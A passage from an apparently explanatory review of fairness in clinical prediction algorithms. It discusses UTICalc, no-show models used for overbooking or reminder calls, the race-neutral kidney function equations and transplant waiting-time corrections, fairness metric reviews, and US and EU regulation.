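Anderson and colleagues then square each total's distance from $1,117.50, a figure they chose so that using a catheter and not using one would score equally in the tree at a 2 per cent risk. For an uninfected child, the total is $900 without a catheter and about $1,324 with one. The second figure is slightly closer to $1,117.50, so a needless catheterisation scores slightly better than none. This measure therefore cannot show whether the extra catheters harmed Black children.

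There is also a general reason to expect that adding or removing race as a predictor will change a model's benefit only slightly. Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024), in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, compared diabetes models with and without race. Both models gave the same screening advice to 94 per cent of people. Most of the others had risks near the threshold, where screening does about as much good as harm, so including race raised overall utility by only 0.2 per cent. Something similar may be true of UTICalc, but finding out would require a better measure of utility.

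The tool has changed again since the versions that Anderson and colleagues compared. Since 2023 it has recommended testing when the risk is above 5 per cent and a discussion with the family when it is between 2 and 5 per cent. Kinlin, Gravel and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Urinary Tract Infection in Young Febrile Children in the Emergency Department*, followed 2,561 children at two Canadian hospitals, 111 of whom had infections. With a 2 per cent threshold, doctors would have tested 1,719 children and missed 4 infections. With a 5 per cent threshold, they would have tested 731 and missed 20. Using their own judgement, they tested 1,157 and missed 2. Kinlin and colleagues reported no results by race, so we cannot tell from their study whether the infections the tool would miss are concentrated in one group.

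### Whether group fairness is to blame

A defender of group fairness can reply that the problem in the care-management case was the label rather than the fairness criterion. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias by comparing Black and White patients at the same score, and they used the same comparison to measure how well the new label worked. Leaving race out of the algorithm had not prevented the bias, and an auditor who refused to compare racial groups would have missed it. Coots and colleagues also attribute the case to label bias.

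This reply is right about audits, which Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah had allowed for, but passing a test still does not show that a tool is fair. The tool passed the calibration test for cost and failed it for illness, and the test itself cannot show which result matters. The manufacturer was able to repeat the audit on its own data, so it could have found the problem earlier by comparing scores with illness as well as cost. To do so, it needed to know that spending on Black patients falls short of their need.

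A defender of group fairness can argue that equal opportunity was a poor criterion for UTICalc. It is measured only in infected children, although most of the children who get a catheter at a 2 per cent threshold are uninfected. The decision is non-polar in Paulus and Kent's terms, because an accurate estimate serves a child best, whether it is high or low. Anderson and colleagues chose equal opportunity because a screening tool is supposed to miss as few infections as possible. That priority is reasonable, but it has to be weighed against the extra catheters.

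Comparing groups can also raise false alarms if the auditor picks the wrong statistic. Coots and colleagues examined a lung cancer model with a screening threshold of 2 per cent. It missed 44 per cent of Hispanic people who had cancer, 28 per cent of Asian people, 13 per cent of White people and 10 per cent of Black people. The threshold was the same for every group, and the gaps reflect the infra-marginality that Corbett-Davies and Goel described. Bringing every group's miss rate to about 15 per cent would require thresholds ranging from 1.1 per cent for Hispanic people to 2.3 per cent for Black people. The higher threshold would deny scans to some Black people who could expect to benefit.

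A widely used tool can come close to meeting a fairness criterion for its label and still pass over sicker Black patients, as the care-management algorithm did. No one knows how often this happens. Coots and colleagues discuss possible label bias in three of the seven algorithms they review, but they chose all seven because their fairness was already disputed, so that proportion may not hold for clinical algorithms in general.

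## Trials and policy changes: what happened to patients

Obermeyer and colleagues showed that Black patients had to be sicker than White patients to get a place in a care-management programme. Their audit could not show how the same patients would have fared under a different tool, or if doctors had chosen without one, and in either case the gap might have been even wider.

Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a change in practice, so researchers estimate its effect by comparing patients whose care changed with similar patients whose care did not. A randomised trial makes the two groups similar by assigning patients to them at random. Where that is impossible, researchers compare outcomes before and after the change, and use people it did not affect to estimate what would have happened without it.

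To learn about a health gap, they have to make the comparison in each group:

change in the gap = (effect in group 1) − (effect in group 2)

Suppose reminder calls cut missed appointments by 6 percentage points in a group that misses many and by 1 point in a group that misses few. The gap between the groups narrows by 5 points. If the effects were swapped, the gap would widen by 5 points, even though the average effect could be the same.

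### Two uses of one prediction

Clinics lose time when patients miss appointments, so developers have built models to predict who will miss one. Flagel (2026), in *Prediction without intervention*, counts 52 published studies of such models since 2010 and argues that the models have changed care very little. A clinic can respond to a high predicted risk by booking another patient into the same slot or by helping the first patient attend.

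*Overbooked and Overlooked* (Samorani, Harris and colleagues, 2019) examines the first response, using data from a large specialty clinic where Black patients missed more appointments than other patients. Scheduling software is designed to minimise a weighted sum of patients' waiting time and the doctor's idle time and overtime. *Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI* (Shanklin, Samorani and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the result with five patients and four half-hour slots. The most efficient schedule double-books the two patients least likely to attend and puts the next least likely patient in the following slot. If both double-booked patients arrive, one waits half an hour and the patient in the following slot also starts late.

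Under this system, Black patients in the clinic's data waited about 30 per cent longer than other patients. This could happen even if the predictions were accurate. Shanklin and colleagues attribute much of the difference in attendance to poverty and warn of a feedback loop in which patients who have had bad experiences find care harder to reach, or stop seeking it.

They compare four remedies, with results from Samorani's experiments.

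| Change to the system | Extra wait for Black patients | Loss of efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 30% | none |
| Give every patient the same predicted risk | none | 14% |
| Leave socio-economic data out of the model | 10% | 4% |
| Minimise the wait of the individuals expected to wait longest | 8% | 4% |
| Minimise the wait of the racial group expected to wait longest | not statistically significant | 1% |

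Giving everyone the same predicted risk satisfies all three parity criteria and equalised the waits, but it had the highest cost of the four remedies. The lowest-cost effective remedy kept the unequal predictions but changed how the clinic used them. It used race explicitly and resembles the maximin goal. These figures come from calculations on simulated and real data, so they do not show how patients would respond to a new schedule. A percentage gap in waiting times can also shrink because other patients wait longer.

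*Reducing Disparities in No Show Rates Using Predictive Model-Driven Live Appointment Reminders* (Tarabichi, Higginbotham and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial of the second response at MetroHealth, a Cleveland hospital system that serves many disadvantaged patients. The trial covered adult internal medicine patients with a predicted no-show risk of at least 15 per cent. The model did not use race, and the team checked its calibration separately in Black and white patients before deploying it.

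Between January and September 2022, schedulers called randomly selected patients from this group, in addition to the usual automated reminders. According to Case Western Reserve University's *Case Western Reserve, MetroHealth researchers use AI to improve access to clinics* (2023), the schedulers offered transport or a remote appointment to patients who described obstacles. Flagel reports the results.

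| | Telephone call added | Standard reminders |
|---|---|---|
| Number in each arm | 2,858 | 2,982 |
| Missed appointments, all patients | 33% | 36% |
| Missed appointments, Black patients | 36% | 42% |

The no-show rate fell by 6 percentage points among Black patients, from 42 to 36 per cent, and by 3 points among all patients, so other patients must have improved by less than 3 points and the gap narrowed. The fall among Black patients is a reduction of about a seventh, but the university's announcement reports a 36 per cent reduction, which looks like a misreading of their 36 per cent no-show rate.

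Tarabichi attributed the result to minority patients having less access to reliable internet and using online portals less, but being more likely to answer the phone. If so, the calls helped by reaching people the automated reminders had missed, and the benefit had nothing to do with error rates.

The two projects involved different models and clinics, but one American health system considered using the same software for both overbooking and outreach. According to Flagel, the vendor's no-show model used ethnicity, religion and financial class as inputs. The health system rejected overbooking on equity grounds and tried outreach in 12 clinics instead. Missed appointments fell by an average of 9 per cent compared with the previous year, though there was no control group.

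A fairness audit could not have determined that choice, because a calibrated model would pass the audit whether a high score led to a double-booked slot or a telephone call. This is a practical example of the insufficiency claim.

Enforcing demographic parity, which equalizes the distribution of predicted risk across groups, could have opposite effects in the two cases. If clinics used the scores for overbooking, it would spread the overbooked slots more evenly. If clinics used them to decide whom to call with reminders, it would probably take calls away from Black patients, who missed more appointments and benefited more from being called. A developer who knew only the model's scores could not tell which effect to expect.

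### Trials that report outcomes by group

A larger trial had results in the same direction as MetroHealth's. Kavanaugh, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Automated calls added to SMS reminders reduce missed appointments among high-risk patients*, randomised 59,994 high-risk patients at Penn Medicine in Philadelphia over four weeks in 2024. One group received the usual text messages, and the other also received an automated call that let patients confirm, cancel or reschedule. With the call, missed appointments fell from 11.3 to 9.6 per cent, and completed appointments rose from 75.9 to 77.8 per cent. Completion rose most among Black patients, which reduced an existing gap.

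In both trials, researchers randomised which patients got a call, not whether the model was used, so the results show that calling high-risk patients helped but not that the prediction was necessary. Flagel notes that no study has directly compared reminders for high-risk patients with reminders for everyone. Both trials also measured attendance, which doesn't show whether patients' health improved.

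Using a model to choose which patients to call can create a gap between groups. *External Validation of an EHR-Based Model for Risk of Patient No-Show* found a no-show model modestly useful at thresholds between 20 and 30 per cent, but warned that, depending on the threshold, patients from some racial and ethnic groups could miss out on outreach.

A predictive model cannot narrow a gap between groups if staff don't act on its predictions. Laverty, McCawley and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of how a predictive model pilot intervention addresses patient non-attendance*, followed nine outpatient services in an English hospital trust. The supplier had removed sex, ethnicity and other protected characteristics from the model because of concerns about bias. Staff were often unsure whom to call or how to record the calls, and in the first phase they called between 3 and 39 per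 cent of potential patients, depending on the service. Missed appointments fell significantly in three services, but all three were also trying other ways to improve attendance. The study had no control group, so Laverty and colleagues could not separate the pilot's effect from the effects of those other efforts.

Results by group are rare even in this well-studied area. Of the 17 studies and reviews in Flagel's table, only the entry for the MetroHealth trial gives an outcome by race. One of the reviews covers seven randomised trials and one non-randomised study of interventions guided by predictions. Targeted telephone calls reduced missed appointments by a median of 39 per cent across three trials, while the effect of overbooking was very uncertain. The review found only limited information on equity.

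Evaluation is also limited in emergency medicine. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* (Saleem, Zare Bidoki and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies evaluating AI tools for emergency departments. Only eight included a live or prospective evaluation, and seven relied entirely on old records. The review identifies insufficient attention to reducing inequity as a persistent barrier to adoption.

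### Kidney function and the queue for transplants

Policy changes can reach far more patients than most trials. The best-documented example here concerns the equations that doctors use to estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. The equations give an estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), and a lower eGFR means worse function. In the United States, patients can start accruing waiting time for a donated kidney once their eGFR falls to 20 or they begin regular dialysis. More waiting time can give them higher priority.

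For years, two widely used equations multiplied Black patients' results, by 1.159 in one and 1.210 in the other (HCPLive, 2026). Their developers added the multipliers because Black participants in the underlying studies had higher measured kidney function than other participants with the same creatinine level. The multipliers could delay a patient's place in the queue, because someone whose eGFR would be 18 without one got 20.9 or 21.8 and did not qualify. Black patients reached the threshold only when their eGFR without the multiplier had fallen to 17.3 or 16.5.

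The rule looked neutral because its threshold of 20 was the same for everyone, but the scores that hospitals compared with it depended on race. This is close to what Benjamin originally meant by a technical veneer. The United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), which administered the rule, is now trying to have a proposed class action dismissed. Law360's *Organ Network Says Kidney Race Bias Claims Can't Proceed* reports UNOS's argument that the policy was "silent" on how hospitals calculated the scores.

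The national transplant network (OPTN) required race-neutral equations from 27 July 2022. *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* points out that this applied only to new registrations, so it did not help Black patients who had already joined the list late. From 5 January 2023, according to UNOS's *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation*, Black candidates whom the old equations had disadvantaged could have their waiting time backdated. OPTN policy gives eligible candidates the time they would have had under a race-neutral calculation, with the threshold still at 20.

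The first step removed race from a formula, as UTICalc's developers had done, and the second used race openly to make up for a past loss, based on each patient's own records. Neither was a parity constraint. The first fits a principle from Ladin and colleagues' panel, that models should use race only where leaving it out would harm people of colour.

A race-free formula does not guarantee equal access. UCSF's *For Black patients, nixing 'race adjustment' may improve kidney transplant odds* describes a comparison of two such formulas. Racial differences in the waiting time patients could accrue before dialysis remained with the formula that used two substances in the blood, creatinine and cystatin, but not with the one that used creatinine alone.

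### Before and after the formula changed

*2 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report* (Li, 2024) compared the periods before and after the first step. It measured transplant chances for people listed in the year before or after the change, and death rates over the two years on each side.

| | Deceased-donor transplant within a year of listing: before | After | Deaths per 100 patient-years on the list: before | After |
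|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 23.7% | 26.9% | 5.14 | 4.27 |
| White | 20.6% | 21.8% | 6.35 | 5.17 |
| Hispanic | 23.0% | 23.9% | 5.81 | 4.14 |
| Asian | 18.0% | 21.3% | 5.01 | 4.47 |

Li concludes that Black candidates' access improved as intended. Their chance of a transplant within a year rose by 2 percentage points more than White candidates' did. But Asian candidates, to whom the multiplier never applied, gained as much as Black candidates. Something other than the formula must have been raising transplant rates, and the table cannot show how much it contributed to Black candidates' gain.

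Deaths fell in every group, and Li acknowledges that the policy may not explain the fall among Black candidates. The earlier period also included the worst of the covid-19 pandemic. The figures for Black patients alone would have made the reform appear to have saved lives.

The evidence is better for how patients qualify, which the formula affects directly. Among newly listed Black candidates, the share who qualified through maintenance dialysis fell from 63 to 52 per cent, while the share who qualified on a laboratory result at registration rose from 35 to 46 per cent. Among Black transplant recipients, the share who got a kidney before starting dialysis rose from 11.5 to 15 per cent. Li gives these figures only for Black patients, so they lack a comparison group, but they are consistent with more patients qualifying earlier. The second step began less than six months after the first, so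 their effects are hard to separate.

### Giving back lost waiting time

A study by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues, published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in March 2026, examined the second step in 181,314 transplant candidates, 31 per cent of them Black. HealthDay reports that 21,119 candidates had their waiting time corrected by June 2025. They gained a median of 1.7 years and a total of 51,061 years. The mean gain was therefore about 2.4 years, because some patients had lost far more than the median.

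BlackDoctor's *Correcting Race-Based Kidney Equations Led to More Kidney Transplants for Black Candidates* reports that Khazanchi's team used an interrupted time series. This method compares the transplant rate after a policy with its earlier trend. The policy was associated with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates. Boston Medical Center's *New study finds early success in a nationwide intervention* reports that rates rose for those listed before dialysis and those listed after it.

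This is stronger evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison, but it is not a trial. The data began in January 2022, so there was only a year to establish the earlier trend, and the race-neutral formula was introduced midway through that year.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the rate rose straight after the policy and then levelled off. A one-off correction should produce roughly this pattern, because patients with restored waiting time move up the queue, get their kidneys and leave the list. The correction does not help people who never reach the list, and ConsultantLive reports that experts blame continuing barriers to listing for the recent lack of progress.

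Many eligible patients got nothing back. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* followed up 274 Black patients at one transplant centre.

| What happened | Patients |
|---|---|
| Received a waiting-time correction | 109 |
| Lacked the required laboratory records | 104 |
| Already had a transplant | 26 |
| Had left the list | 26 |
| Had died | 9 |

To get time back, a patient needed an old blood test showing that their kidneys had already declined far enough. Patients who got none back were more likely to have only recent results from maintenance dialysis. Those who had reached a specialist late or gone without regular tests could find it hardest to prove the time they had lost, because unequal care had left their records incomplete.

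Missing records also complicate comparisons among Black patients. According to CU Anschutz, the University of Colorado's medical campus, its researcher Schold analysed the policy's first year and found that about 32 per cent of Black candidates' listings received a correction, and that these candidates had a significantly higher rate of deceased-donor transplants. Patients with good records were more likely to qualify, so some of that difference may reflect better earlier care rather than the extra waiting time.

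Donated kidneys are scarce, so moving one person up the queue moves others down. In Li's figures, the number of transplants rose in every racial and ethnic group over the two years, while the share going to Black patients rose from 28.4 to 30.2 per cent and the share going to White patients fell from 42.6 to 40.0 per cent. Some patients in other groups probably waited longer than they would have under the old rules. The case for the policy is that their earlier places in the queue were based on an unfair measure, and this argument does not depend on equal transplant rates.

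### The missing test of parity

No published trial appears to have compared a parity-constrained clinical model with an unconstrained one and then measured patients' outcomes by group. The claim that enforcing parity harms patients therefore rests on records, simulations and argument, as does the hope that it would bring care to people who now go without it.

The trials and the kidney reforms cannot replace that comparison because they varied something else. MetroHealth and Penn added calls without changing the model. The transplant network changed a formula and then a waiting-time rule. These cases support the view of Pfohl and colleagues that a prediction's value depends on the intervention that follows, but they give little evidence about whether parity constraints are harmful, useless or mildly helpful.

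A direct test would randomise patients or clinics between the two models and keep the intervention and its capacity the same in both arms. Researchers would then compare outcomes within each group to distinguish a real gain for the worse-off group from levelling down. The trial would have to be large, because most patients would get the same recommendation from both models, and any difference in outcomes could come only from the rest. A trial of reminder calls, at least, could be large enough, since Penn Medicine enrolled nearly 60,000 patients in four weeks.

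## Surveys of practice and rules: whether fairness scores serve as a licence

The legitimation claim, that fairness scores serve as a licence, concerns the people who build, approve and use models, so a trial of how parity constraints affect patients would not test it. If the claim is right, we would expect developers to offer fairness scores as proof of equity, hospitals and regulators to accept that proof, and clinicians or patients to trust models more because of it. Reviews of published models give only indirect evidence of this, but they do show how much fairness testing there is to rely on.

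### What the metrics measure

João Matos and colleagues catalogued the fairness metrics for clinical models in *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*. They screened 820 records from 2014 to 2024, included 42 studies and extracted 63 metrics. Researchers had designed only 19 of these for health care, and only one, subgroup net benefit, measures clinical utility. Many of the others came from computer science, where researchers often tested them on predicting reoffending or on credit scoring.

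Matos and colleagues divide the metrics by whether they compare predictions with recorded outcomes. The 48 performance-dependent metrics do, and they include equal opportunity, equalised odds and calibration. The 15 performance-independent metrics, such as demographic parity, use only the predictions.

Performance-dependent metrics make sense if the records represent patients fairly. Matos and colleagues give the example of a model that helps decide which men need a prostate biopsy. Biopsies reliably show whether a man has aggressive cancer, so an auditor can use the results to count the model's errors, although this count may miss unequal access to follow-up tests. If the label instead reflects unequal access to care, satisfying a performance-dependent metric preserves that inequality.

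Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah make a similar complaint, that group fairness leaves out how the data arise. But ignoring the label does not solve the problem. Matos and colleagues suggest that a performance-independent metric, which does not use the label, might have exposed the bias in the care-management algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues audited. Demographic parity would have suggested that the algorithm favoured Black patients, because it selected them more often than White patients. Conditional statistical parity, which compares selection rates among patients who are alike in some legitimate respect, could have revealed the bias if that respect were the number of chronic illnesses. The auditor would still have needed to know that illness was the right thing to hold constant.

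The review also advises developers on which metrics to use.

| Metric | Advice | Main reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Use with caution | Suits only groups with the same risk |
| Conditional statistical parity | Recommended under conditions | Allows for legitimate differences, such as other illnesses |
| Equal opportunity | Use with caution | Needs the other error rate beside it, and a justified threshold |
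| Equalised odds | Inadvisable | Merges two error rates into a figure that is hard to interpret |
| Calibration within groups | Use with caution | Needs a plot for each group and a measure of ranking |
| Equal AUC | Recommended with a calibration measure | Covers only how well the model ranks patients |
| Subgroup net benefit | Recommended if there is a clear clinical rationale | Reflects the quality of decisions, but needs more testing |

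Matos and colleagues advise against equalised odds, even though they describe it as widely used. They prefer a minimum acceptable performance for every group to parity regardless of the consequences. They also found that researchers rarely report confidence intervals for fairness metrics, so readers often cannot tell whether a passing score reflects real parity or only a small sample.

A passing fairness score can also become outdated. The review describes a study by Davis and others of models that predicted complications after surgery in US veterans. Over ten years, the pneumonia model's accuracy fell more for Black patients than for White patients, and the gap in accuracy between the two groups widened.

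### How often developers run the tests

Fairness scores cannot reassure anyone if developers do not calculate them. In *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Rountree and Lin reviewed 45 recent high-impact articles, 23 on models of cardiovascular disease and 22 on models of covid-19, and found that none evaluated a fairness metric. Some articles had separate models for men and women (26 per cent of the cardiovascular articles and 9 per cent of the covid-19 articles), but none had separate models by race or ethnicity. Among the cardiovascular articles with data on race or ethnicity, 92 per cent drew more than half of their patients from a single racial or ethnic group.

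Rountree and Lin searched in November 2023 and looked only at prominent articles on two diseases, so practice may be better elsewhere or may have improved since. Still, their finding poses a problem for the legitimation claim, because these models became prominent without a published fairness score. A misleading pass on a fairness measure therefore cannot explain why people accepted them.

Developers who test for fairness tend to check the same few groups. *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown* (Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk, 2025) reviewed 73 studies of group fairness in healthcare AI. Ninety per cent of the studies defined groups by demographic characteristics, most often sex (67 per cent) and race or ethnicity (64 per cent). Only 19 per cent used socioeconomic characteristics, 14 per cent used clinical ones such as another illness, and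 5 per cent used features of the institution such as the type of scanner. Six studies compared patients by insurance and five by income. A model could therefore pass the usual audit and still work badly for uninsured patients.

### What hospitals and patients make of a pass

Mahamadou and colleagues also describe how Stanford Health Care assesses tools before using them. It conducts an ethical assessment, simulates the tool's usefulness, estimates its cost and plans how to monitor it, so a fairness score alone would not be enough for approval. For the ethical assessment, the assessors heard from 28 patients, clinicians and developers about three tools. One of their questions was whether any patients or clinicians were more likely than others to be harmed.

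One tool predicts readmission within thirty days, like the model in the nurse-call example, and helps select patients for a programme that eases the move home. The interviews identified four groups who might be at risk from this tool, six for a tool that discourages unnecessary laboratory tests, and one for a tool that looks for a rare heart condition. Most of the eleven groups were defined by socioeconomic or clinical factors, which published studies seldom check. Interviews can reveal a reason for concern, but someone still has to measure how large the harm is.

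Stroud, Anzabi and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic take a similar view of fairness scores in *Toward Safe and Ethical Implementation of Health Care Artificial Intelligence* (2024), writing that the absence of measured bias is "insufficient for a system to be acceptable, but it is necessary". The first half is the insufficiency claim. Calling the absence of measured bias necessary is too strong if it means that a model must pass every parity test, because Hedden's coin example shows that a fair procedure can have unequal error rates. It is more plausible if it means that hospitals must look for disparities and explain any they find.

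Stanford and Mayo are large academic centres with their own ethics researchers. A small hospital that buys a model from a vendor may have nobody to investigate further after reading "no significant difference between groups". The two accounts also describe what staff recommend or do in formal assessments, and do not show how much weight a committee gives a good score when it votes.

Some apparent evidence for the legitimation claim concerns the authority of algorithms in general. *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* (Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) discusses a 2007 tool that estimated whether a woman with a previous caesarean could safely give birth vaginally. The tool predicted less success for African American and Hispanic women, and doctors who relied on it steered non-White women towards further caesareans. Its developers removed race in 2021. The paper warns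 that when developers build social biases into an algorithm, the biases become "hidden and legitimized". This supports Benjamin's original charge about software but not the later one about fairness tests, because the tool's authority did not come from passing a fairness test.

A Danish survey comes closer to testing the effect of a fairness label. In *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Ploug, Sundby and colleagues (2021) asked 1,027 adults to choose between imaginary hospital AI systems and worked out how much each feature influenced their choices. A doctor's final responsibility for the decision accounted for 46.8 per cent of the total weight, an explanation of the decision for 27.3 per cent, and testing for discrimination for 14.8 per cent.

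The survey suggests that people find a system more acceptable if somebody has tested it for discrimination, which is part of what the legitimation claim predicts. But the respondents cared much more about having a doctor in charge, and they were choosing between descriptions, not receiving care. The survey also doesn't show that they would have accepted a test of error rates as proof of fair treatment. Researchers could study this by showing clinicians the same model with and without a passed test, and telling some of them that the label was unreliable. The pass would be working as a veneer if it still raised clinicians' trust after that warning.

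### What reporting guidelines require

Under TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist for articles about clinical prediction models, researchers should describe and justify any steps they took to make a model fair and report how it performs in important subgroups. Chakradeo and colleagues describe fairness reporting as now mandatory, but researchers are bound by the checklist only as far as journals enforce it. Matos and colleagues, including TRIPOD+AI's lead author, Gary Collins, say that it and similar guidelines treat fairness cautiously and in little detail. Researchers can comply with TRIPOD+AI by reporting unequal results, and the checklist does not entitle them to call a model equitable on the basis of equal ones.

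The GUIDE statement by Ladin and colleagues has 31 items, including a premise that no single concept of fairness is universally accepted and that fairness criteria conflict. For models used to ration care, the GUIDE panel asks for a "fairness assessment", which examines how the model would affect the distribution of resources between racial and ethnic groups. The panel also asks health systems to keep auditing fairness and to correct the model if it misses goals they have set.

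GUIDE recommends comparing AUC and calibration instead of error rates for the separate question of whether a model predicts well in each group. Ladin and colleagues illustrate why with two million simulated patients in two groups. They tested the formula that had generated the outcomes, so every risk estimate was right.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the outcome | 7.1% | 13.0% |
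| AUC | 0.683 | 0.684 |
| Sensitivity at a 10% threshold | 42% | 78% |
| Specificity at a 10% threshold | 81% | 46% |

An auditor who required equal opportunity would have rejected this model. A calibration check would have given the right answer, though Ladin and colleagues warn that the usual performance measures cannot detect a biased label. Both guidelines therefore treat group statistics as evidence to report and interpret, and neither treats parity as sufficient.

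### What the law requires

Section 1557 of the US Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule under this section bars hospitals and other covered organisations from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools", which include clinical prediction models. It requires them to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as inputs, and to reduce the risk that using these tools leads to discrimination.

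The rule does not name a fairness metric, and a hospital cannot satisfy it merely by showing equal error rates. But its focus on inputs could falsely reassure hospitals in a different way, because they have no specific duty to look for tools that leave out all the listed characteristics. The general ban on discrimination still applies to those tools. The supplier of the no-show model in Laverty and colleagues' study had removed protected characteristics, so a hospital might not have to look for a similar American tool, though most clinical models use age or sex and would be covered.

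The wider law has since moved away from examining unequal effects. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order asking federal agencies not to enforce rules on disparate impact, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Education Department removes key rules against discrimination*. A policy has a disparate impact if it looks neutral but disadvantages a protected group. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a final rule, discussed in KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026), that stopped it using disparate impact to determine discrimination under Title VI, the federal ban on racial discrimination in publicly funded programmes. Section 1557 is separate but relies on Title VI for its protection against racial discrimination, so the change makes future enforcement of the rule on decision support tools uncertain.

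This change could lead hospitals to use fairness scores as a defence less often, because they have less need to defend unequal effects if the regulator no longer treats those effects as discrimination. It also gives hospitals less reason to look for problems like the one in the care-management algorithm, which did not use race.

Another US rule was meant to give hospitals more information. ONC, the HHS office that certifies health software, has required developers to supply details of the predictive tools in certified products, as Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains. These "model cards" describe what the developer did to make the tool fair. ONC proposed dropping the model card requirements entirely in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. It cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal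 signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*.

ONC scheduled the final version, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), for publication on 28 October 2026, and most of it takes effect 60 days after publication. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, reports that the office kept most of its core aims but scaled back the proposal significantly. The proposal is therefore not a reliable guide to what developers must now disclose. It does suggest that the office saw the cards as paperwork of doubtful value, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the office treated fairness information as a licence.

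The European Union's AI Act classes many AI medical devices as high-risk. Their developers must examine the data for biases that could harm people's health or lead to discrimination, and take steps to prevent and reduce them. The Act does not say which groups' error rates should match or how closely. These duties were due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by a year. Nobody yet knows how assessors will respond to a model that passes a parity test.

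Technical standards could eventually create something like a safe harbour in Europe. Under the Act, officials presume that a system meets a requirement if it complies with an officially recognised standard covering it. If such a standard limited the gap in error rates between groups, developers would have a strong reason to aim for that limit.

American employment law shows how a rule of thumb can come to serve as a licence. Under the four-fifths rule, officials generally see a warning sign when an employer selects one group at less than 80 per cent of the rate for the most-selected group. Computer scientists turned this ratio into a fairness metric called "disparate impact", but Matos and colleagues point out that satisfying the rule is neither necessary nor sufficient for complying with disparate impact law. A developer who advertises a ratio of 0.8 as proof of legal compliance would therefore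 be overclaiming.

### Why institutions want a number

Hospitals still have to decide which models to use, and a committee told to promote justice has little to check. Stroud and colleagues value audits as concrete evidence of a disparity and its size. As Paulus and Kent argued, outsiders can also dispute a written criterion more easily than a doctor's instinct.

There is good reason to measure disparities, but that does not justify treating a particular result as approval. Outsiders can contest a score only if they know the outcome label, threshold, groups and sample size. A certificate showing only that a model passed is about as hard to challenge as a doctor's instinct.

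Statements of principle can also mislead. Stroud and colleagues warn of "ethics washing", in which an organisation announces principles without acting on them and so appears to govern its tools responsibly. Replacing fairness scores with ethical language would not remove the problem the critique describes.

### What to report instead

One proposal is to report net benefit for each subgroup. In the decision-theory example, this would have shown the harm to group 2 even though the error rates were equal. But subgroup net benefit is a performance-dependent metric, so any error in the label also affects it.

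The earlier example of missed diagnoses shows how serious this can be. Each group had 1,000 patients, and doctors had diagnosed only half of the ill patients in group 2. Suppose the right threshold is 20 per cent and treatment restores half of what a patient loses through illness.

| | Group 1 | Group 2, judged by diagnoses | Group 2, judged by actual illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 200 | 100 | 200 |
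| True positives | 160 | 80 | 100 |
| False positives | 160 | 180 | 160 |
| Net benefit | 0.120 | 0.035 | 0.060 |
| Subgroup net benefit | 0.860 | 0.918 | 0.830 |

Group 2 seems much better off than group 1 when judged by diagnoses, but it is worse off. A hospital that relied on diagnoses to identify the worse-off group would give priority to group 1. Subgroup net benefit is closer to what matters to patients than equalised odds is, but in this case it would support the wrong decision.

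The other proposal would require an ethical case for each use of a model. JustEFAB, a guideline that McCradden and others presented in 2023, applies medical ethics and theories of justice from a model's design through to its use. Developers who follow it treat choices between fairness goals as ethical decisions. The guideline also includes a silent trial, in which the model makes predictions about current patients without influencing their care, followed by an evaluation in practice.

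Chakradeo and colleagues offer a simpler version, a list of questions developed with three clinicians and three patients. Clinicians ask who built the algorithm, what it is for, which patients it suits and what might go wrong. Applying the questions to the growth charts that Danish doctors use for unborn babies drew attention to the charts' reliance on Scandinavian data. Babies of some other backgrounds are naturally smaller or larger, so doctors may wrongly classify them as abnormal and order unnecessary monitoring. Comparing error rates against the charts' own definition of normal would have missed this problem.

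An ethical case could also have uncovered the missed diagnoses, because someone would have had to ask how patients in group 2 get diagnosed. But asking whether doctors miss illness does not reveal how many patients they miss. Ethical cases also take time and expertise, they are hard to compare between hospitals, and a determined sponsor can write a persuasive one for a bad tool.

The two proposals work better together. The ethical case would state what the label stands for, what the intervention does, which patients might be worse off and why the threshold is right. The hospital would then report net benefit for each subgroup with a confidence interval and show how the result depends on doubtful assumptions. In the example, group 2 is worse off than group 1 if doctors have missed at least 66 ill patients in group 2. If the hospital published this figure, its critics would know to check how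 many ill patients doctors had missed.
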